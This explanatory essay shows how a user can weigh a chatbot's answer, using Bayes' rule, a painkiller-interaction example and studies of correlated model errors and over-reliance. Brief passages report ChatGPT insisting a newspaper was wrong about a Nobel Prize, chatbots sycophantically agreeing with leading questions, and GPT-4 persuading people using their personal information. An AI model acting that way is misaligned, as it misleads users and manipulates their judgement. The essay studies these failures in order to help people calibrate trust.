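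Experiments can test the claim itself, but often, as with the 99-author paper, only a large laboratory has the resources to run them. A repeated study can also be wrong by chance. When there is no effect, an experiment using the usual 5% threshold will still find one about one time in 20. Two independent experiments will both make this mistake about one time in 400, but if both teams use the same faulty instrument, the second adds much less. A result from one country's hospitals also may not hold in another's.

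A user can check a forecast by waiting, but the result often comes too late to help. If a chatbot gives a 70% chance that interest rates will fall within a year, and she takes out a loan because of it, she'll find out what rates did only after she has signed. She also can't judge from a single outcome whether 70% was a good estimate. She can check a long record of similar forecasts, but there may be no such record for rare events or for events 20 years away.

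Personal advice is the hardest to check. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her job to look after her father. She can verify the facts in the answer, such as how much notice she must give and what the carer's allowance pays. But she can make only one choice, so she will never see how the other would have turned out. If things go badly, the advice might still have been good. Her choice may also change what she cares about, so that she judges the advice by standards she didn't have when she asked. A friend's goodwill matters most here, because it gives the friend a reason to think about what she has failed to ask.

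### How much dependence is left

Proof checkers also reduce how much collaborators need to trust one another. The physicists could combine their work only by trusting that the other groups had been honest and careful. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that with a checker, mathematicians can divide a problem into pieces, let strangers or machines solve them, and put the pieces back together knowing that each is correct. They don't need to know whether a contributor is competent or even human.

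For the proof itself, machine checking gives researchers an alternative to trusting one another's character, which Hardwig thought they didn't have. They still need people to read the statement, write the checkers and report the results, but those people do the same job for thousands of theorems, and outsiders can repeat much of their work. A reader who believes the Riemann hypothesis because of their reports relies on them, but doesn't have to expect goodwill from any of them, because so many strangers have repeated the check that a false report wouldn't last long.

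The exception gets smaller as claims get harder to check. A reader who can open a source but not repeat its experiment depends on the honesty of whoever did the work, and someone who asks for advice about her father has hardly anything to check. So the practical claim that people could know very little without accepting what others tell them holds for most of what they want to know. Someone who asks a chatbot these questions can trust it only for the parts she has no way to check, and ask it to put as much of the answer as possible in a form that she or somebody else can check.

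## Working out how far to believe an answer

Suppose the patient with the new painkiller asks a chatbot whether she can take it with her blood pressure tablets, and it answers that the two are unsafe together. The pharmacy has closed and she can't safely test the claim on herself, so she has to decide how firmly to believe it and whether that is firm enough to act on.

She can only put a probability on a claim that is either true or false. Lo (2026), in *How to know if you can trust an AI's answer*, points out that AI systems present facts, interpretations, drafts and strategic documents in much the same fluent, authoritative form. "Unsafe" could express a fact about the medicines or a judgement about how much risk is too much. So *h* will be the factual claim that taking the two together at the usual doses substantially raises the risk of kidney damage.

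### Bayes' rule for a report

The patient needs three numbers. The prior, *p*, is how likely she thought *h* was before she read the answer. The others are *a*, the chance that the chatbot would give this warning if *h* is true, and *f*, the chance that it would give the same warning if *h* is false. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(*h* given the report) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose one in five pairs like hers is dangerous, and the chatbot gives a warning for 95% of dangerous pairs and 5% of safe ones. Then *p* = 0.2, *a* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05, and the result is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or about 0.83.

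If the chatbot checks 1,000 pairs, 200 of them dangerous, it warns about 190 of the dangerous pairs and 40 of the 800 safe ones. It judges 95% of all pairs correctly, but only 190 of its 230 warnings, or 83%, are correct, because safe pairs are more common and so produce a fair number of false alarms.

The pharmacist could estimate *a* and *f* from her log if she counts dangerous and safe pairs separately. The patient has no log, but she can try a few values to see which matter. If *f* were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the probability that the pair is dangerous would fall to 0.54. Her wording could also change *f*, so a neutral question gets her a more useful answer. If she wrote "I've heard these are dangerous together, is that right?", a sycophantic chatbot might wrongly agree for half of the safe pairs, and the probability would fall to 0.32.

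The prior matters as well. If only one pair in 100 like hers were dangerous, the same warning from the same chatbot would raise the probability to only 16%. Hume's Indian prince reasoned in a similar way when he disbelieved reports of frost, and his mistake shows that limited experience can lead someone to set a prior too low.

So far *a* and *f* have been fixed, but a surprising report is also evidence about the source. In a simple model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or produces its reports at random, and the hearer doesn't know which. Suppose the patient is 90% sure that the chatbot is reliable about medicines, and that an unreliable one would warn about half of all pairs. This gives the same values as before, *a* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05. After the warning, she should be 83% sure that the pair is dangerous, but her confidence that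 the chatbot is reliable should fall from 90% to 78%. If the prior probability that the pair is dangerous were one in 100, her confidence in the chatbot should fall to 15%. With the original prior, if an independent source then confirmed the danger, her confidence in the chatbot should rise to 94%.

People seem to reason roughly like this in simple tasks. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) studied how people's views of a source and its message affect each other. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch ran an experiment that varied whether sources were independent or shared a background, and its results also support Bovens and Hartmann's model.

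### What a second answer adds

If the patient asks a second source that is as accurate as the chatbot and makes its mistakes independently, a second warning raises the probability from 0.83 to about 0.99. Her prior odds were 1 to 4, and each independent warning multiplies the odds by *a* / *f*, which is 19. One warning therefore makes them 19 to 4, and two make them 361 to 4.

Now suppose the second source copies the chatbot nine times in ten and otherwise judges for itself. After the chatbot gives a warning, the second source will repeat it with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995 if the pair is dangerous, and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905 if it is safe. These probabilities are almost equal, so the second warning multiplies the odds by only 1.1, and the probability of danger rises from 0.83 to 0.84.

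A source that always copied another would add nothing to it, however accurate it was. The philosopher Alvin Goldman used this kind of argument to warn novices against simply counting the experts on each side. *When experts disagree* (2006) replies that his principle about copied opinions does not always hold. A copier who chooses carefully whom to copy may be an exception. If a colleague of the pharmacist adopts the view of whichever drug reference has proved most accurate, his agreement is some evidence that the reference is good. The patient gains nothing from this if she already knows how good the reference is.

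Asking the same chatbot again provides little independent confirmation, because the same parameters produce both answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 people put hard questions to OpenAI models 50 times each. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. More consistent answers were somewhat more likely to be right in every comparison, but the link was weak for GPT-4.1, the most consistent model on these questions. GPT-4.1 is an older model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes.

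A chatbot can also give many reasons that add no evidence. In January 2026 the philosopher Brian Earp read in the *New York Times* that the Venezuelan politician María Corina Machado had won the Nobel Peace Prize. When he asked ChatGPT 5.2 why, it denied that she had. Earp (2026) recounts in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* that he pasted in the newspaper's sentence, and ChatGPT replied that the newspaper was wrong and had probably confused the prize with another one. Earp briefly wondered whether both the newspaper and his memory were mistaken. The award was recent, so the chatbot's first denial deserved little weight, and its later ones repeated the same error with more detail.

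A chatbot from another company is a better check on an answer than a second copy of the same chatbot, but the two are far from independent. They learn from overlapping texts, and developers train them in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or a base architecture, and also when each model is more accurate.

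Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap in nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

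*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here φ was 0.391, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent votes (9 / 4.13). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed about many of them too. But models that all differ from most people in the same way are not giving independent opinions.

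Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that the patient can use. If two sources accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In one of their comparisons, which took judgements from the models' internal states, the correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. Suppose two chatbots each wrongly warn about 5% of safe pairs. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly warn about 0.25% of safe pairs. With a correlation of 0.26, the figure is about 1.5%, six times as high. If their misses on dangerous pairs are as correlated as their false alarms, a patient warned by two chatbots from different families can be about 94% sure that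 the pair is dangerous, compared with about 92% for two from the same family. So choosing a second chatbot from a different company helps a little, but much less than an independent source would. Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small benefit in their own data, where two models of the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims and two from different families both accepted 8.9%.

Language models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd. The measure probably exaggerates the overlap, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who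 independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

People can also repeat a chatbot's answer. If the patient's sister says the medicines are dangerous together because she asked the same chatbot, her warning is not a second opinion. Spiro looked for this influence in the forecasts on 179 questions that were open on a forecasting website when ChatGPT appeared. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but their general movement towards the truth explained the shift. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence, and people who forecast as a hobby may be less likely than most to copy a chatbot.

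The patient's best second source is therefore one whose answer has a different basis from the chatbot's, such as a drug reference or a pharmacist who consults one. If the chatbot's answer came from a drug reference, she should open that reference and rely on it instead of counting it as a second warning.

She can also test the chatbot's consistency by asking in one conversation whether the medicines are safe together and in another whether they are unsafe. Gorbett and colleagues use this kind of check to find errors that two models share.

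### How sure is sure enough to act

Whether 83% is enough depends on what she would do about it. Let *P* be the probability that an answer is true, *B* the benefit of acting on it if it is true, and *L* the loss from acting on it if it is false. Both are measured against not acting. Acting is worth *PB* − (1 − *P*)*L* on average, which is zero or more when

*P* ≥ *L* / (*L* + *B*)

Suppose she counts a night of pain as a loss of 1 and kidney damage as a loss of 20. If she skips the painkiller, she loses 1 if the warning is false and saves 20 if it is true. She should therefore skip it if she is more than 1/21, or about 5%, sure that it would damage her kidneys. She was already 20% sure before she asked, so she should skip it with or without the warning.

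The answer "safe" would have changed it. The chatbot gives that answer for 760 of the 800 safe pairs and 10 of the 200 dangerous ones, so a "safe" answer has a 98.7% chance of being right. The table compares four decisions, with losses and benefits in the same rough units.

| What she would do | *L* | *B* | How sure she must be | How sure she is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the painkiller after "unsafe" | 1 | 20 | 5% | 83% |
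| Take the painkiller after "safe" | 20 | 1 | 95% | 98.7% |
| Take it after "safe" when the harm could be fatal | 200 | 1 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Stop her blood pressure tablets after "unsafe" | 50 | 5 | 91% | 83% |

The last two decisions have high stakes, and the chatbot's answer isn't good enough for either, even though in the third row it is almost certainly right. In the fourth, she would stop her tablets to keep taking the painkiller, and if the warning were false, she would risk a stroke needlessly. A second source that mostly copied the first would leave her confidence in the warning at 84%, short of the 91% she needs, while an independent one would bring it to 99%.

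The formula compares only two options, but she can often find out more before choosing. A call to an out-of-hours health line may take her half an hour. That is too long to spend deciding whether to skip one painkiller, but it is a small burden compared with the risk of stopping her tablets.

### Deferring to the machine's own confidence

When a chatbot gives a probability along with its verdict, the user has to decide whether to adopt that probability. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues argue in *Deference Done Better* (2021) that the obvious rule, copying an expert's probabilities exactly, is too strict because it breaks down for experts who are unsure how far their own opinions deserve to be followed. Suppose an expert is only 70% sure that her probabilities are the right ones to follow. A user who supposes that they are the right ones is 100% sure of it under that supposition, and so can't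 also match the expert's 70%.

Their alternative starts from a weaker condition. Let π be the user's probabilities and *P*(*h*) the expert's probability for *h*. Then, for every threshold *t*,

π(*h* given that *P*(*h*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

In words, if she learns that the expert is at least 80% sure of *h*, she becomes at least 80% sure of it too. The condition also applies to the denial of *h*, so if she learns that the expert thinks *h* is at most 10% likely, she comes to think so too.

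Dorst and colleagues call this Simple Trust. Their stronger standard, Total Trust, extends it from single claims to every quantity the expert might estimate, such as the number of patients a drug will harm. If someone with Total Trust in an expert learns that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, her own must be at least *t* too. Dorst and colleagues prove that someone has Total Trust in an expert exactly when she would rather have any decision made with the expert's probabilities than with her own. Hardly any expert deserves Total Trust on every subject, but for a single yes-or-no question, it requires only Simple Trust.

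Suppose the pharmacist's log contains 100 pairs for which the chatbot gave a probability of danger:

| Chatbot's stated probability | Pairs | Dangerous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 19 |
| 70% | 10 | 6 |
| 10% | 70 | 2 |

When the chatbot gives a pair at least a 90% chance of being dangerous, 19 of 20 pairs (95%) are. When it gives at least 70%, 25 of 30 (83%) are. When it gives at most 10%, only 2 of 70 (about 3%) are. If the log is representative of new pairs, the pharmacist should defer to the chatbot about which pairs are dangerous.

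She still does not have to copy the chatbot's figure. When it gives exactly 70%, only 60% of the pairs are dangerous, so 60% is the better figure. If a decision requires 65%, she would be right not to act, even though 70% would meet the threshold. Deferring means that the chatbot's probabilities are better than the ones she had before she asked, but she may be able to improve on them by using what she knows about its mistakes.

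If only 14 of the 20 pairs in the top row had been dangerous, the condition would fail. She should then be only 70% sure that a pair is dangerous when the chatbot reports at least 90% confidence. The chatbot would still be useful, since these warnings would be right far more often than a guess, but she would have to correct its figures before using them.

### How people misjudge machines

Few people keep a log, and many experiments have found that people judge machines by features that are weak evidence of accuracy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting a system's incorrect output, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. A doctor who accepts a program's wrong diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms over-relies on the program.

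Fluent answers seem to encourage this. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes research in which people who used chatbots were more confident than others even when they were often wrong. Several said the chatbot was more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". In other research, people who read ChatGPT's explanations became less accurate on the questions ChatGPT got wrong. Language models are best at producing plausible explanations, whether or not the conclusion is true, so a plausible explanation barely changes the ratio of *a* to *f*.

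In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues studied a case close to the patient's. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with answers from an AI search engine. *The Decision to Verify* reports that people with access to the AI checked facts significantly less and did worse. When the AI's answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Such hedging helps only if the machine hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong.

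An answer can persuade by being tailored to the reader, as well as by being fluent. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment with 900 people and 600 debates, in which GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents and was more persuasive than human debaters on political topics. This may be partly because it tailored its arguments. A chatbot with a user's medical history could use it to give her a more accurate answer or just a more convincing one, and she would find it hard to tell which.

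People also under-rely on machines, and some hesitate to accept predictions from models that are substantially more accurate than people. A machine's apparent motives can make them even warier, as Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) found in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*. The researchers gave 400 Americans ten tokens each, let them send any number to another player, and tripled the amount sent. The other player could then return some of it. Each participant read that this player was a human or an AI, was skilled or unskilled, and was either a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself.

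| Description of the other player | Average tokens sent to a human | Average tokens sent to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warm ("partner") | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| Cold ("opponent") | 4.85 | 3.47 |

The difference between humans and machines appeared only when the other player was cold. Skill mattered less than warmth for an AI, although the researchers had expected the opposite. People sent 5.56 tokens to skilled players and 4.89 to unskilled ones, whether human or AI.

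Participants read that the "cold" player was out for itself, so the word described its motives as well as its tone. Sending less money to an opponent is sensible, but people penalised a selfish machine more than a selfish human. The researchers suggest that people fear machines with goals of their own. With a chatbot, the danger is that users take tone as a sign of motive. A blunt drug checker may be more accurate than a friendly chatbot, and a developer can change how friendly a chatbot sounds without changing how often it is right.

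Young children notice mistakes, but they may favour a robot over a person when neither has made any. In a 2024 study, Rebecca Stower, Arvid Kappas and Kristyn Sommer showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a robot and a human naming objects. The children preferred to learn new words from whichever had named familiar objects correctly. When both had been right, they leaned towards the robot. They were also more likely to think the human's mistakes were deliberate than the robot's, which suggests they blamed a person for errors in a way they did not blame a machine.

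Older children can repeat a robot's obvious errors. In *Children Conform, Adults Resist* (2018), Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues asked children aged seven to nine which of several lines matched another in length. Alone, the children were right 87% of the time. When a group of small robots gave wrong answers first, this fell to 75%, and about three-quarters of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'. Adults were swayed by other adults but not by the robots. Neither study tested chatbots, and a talking toy that answers a child's questions for years could have a stronger or weaker effect than a few minutes with a robot.

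### What reduces the errors

Making people think before they see the machine's answer seems to help. Designers call such methods cognitive forcing. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to choose before they saw the program's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. The patient can do much the same by writing down how likely she thinks the danger is before she asks, a number she also needs for Bayes' rule.

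Explanations and sources don't always help people judge an answer. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), controlled studies have found that explanations can make people rely on a system more without improving their decisions, and that citations can increase trust even when they give the answer little support. But access to sources can also help people notice wrong answers. These results are compatible if sources help only when people read them. A link straight to the right line of a drug reference makes it easy for the patient to catch a mistake, but if the patient never opens it, it only makes the answer look better.

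Researchers still know more about how people behave in experiments than in ordinary use. Conversation records show what people type next, but not what they believe or later do. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looks beyond these records to what people do on screen, such as copying and pasting while they plan a trip. Copying alone is a doubtful sign of overreliance, because people may also copy an answer they have already checked.

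### The case for healthy distrust

If people who rely on machines too much are taught to trust every answer less, they will reject true answers along with false ones. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, argue that avoiding over-reliance takes an ability to spot reasons not to rely on a particular answer, and that low trust does not supply this ability. They cite evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, so a person can have a lot of both. The patient might trust a chatbot to explain what her tablets do and distrust it about a drug that came out last month.

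In Bayes' rule, a reason for distrust raises *f* or lowers *a*, but only if somebody has noticed it. A separate attitude of distrust can still help, because a wary user is more likely to look for such reasons by asking who made the chatbot, what it learned from and whether anyone has tested it on questions like hers.

In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that people can be right to distrust a system that meets every technical requirement. They imagine a program that estimates a person's risk of various illnesses. Independent agencies have certified it, but a health insurer uses it to raise premiums or refuse cover. A customer has good reason to be careful, because the insurer makes more money if the program overestimates her risk. She may also think no machine should make such a decision.

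The insurer's incentive is a reason to doubt the estimate, and good evidence that the program does not overestimate risk would remove that doubt. The objection to letting a machine decide would remain even if every estimate were correct, so it is no reason to think the estimate is false.

An incentive also makes some of a source's answers more doubtful than others. Suppose the chatbot that warned the patient belongs to a company that sells a rival painkiller, and she thinks this raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to 30%. The warning then leaves her only 44% sure that the pair is dangerous. If the same chatbot warned her about the company's own painkiller, she might put the false-alarm rate at 1%, and the warning would make her 96% sure.
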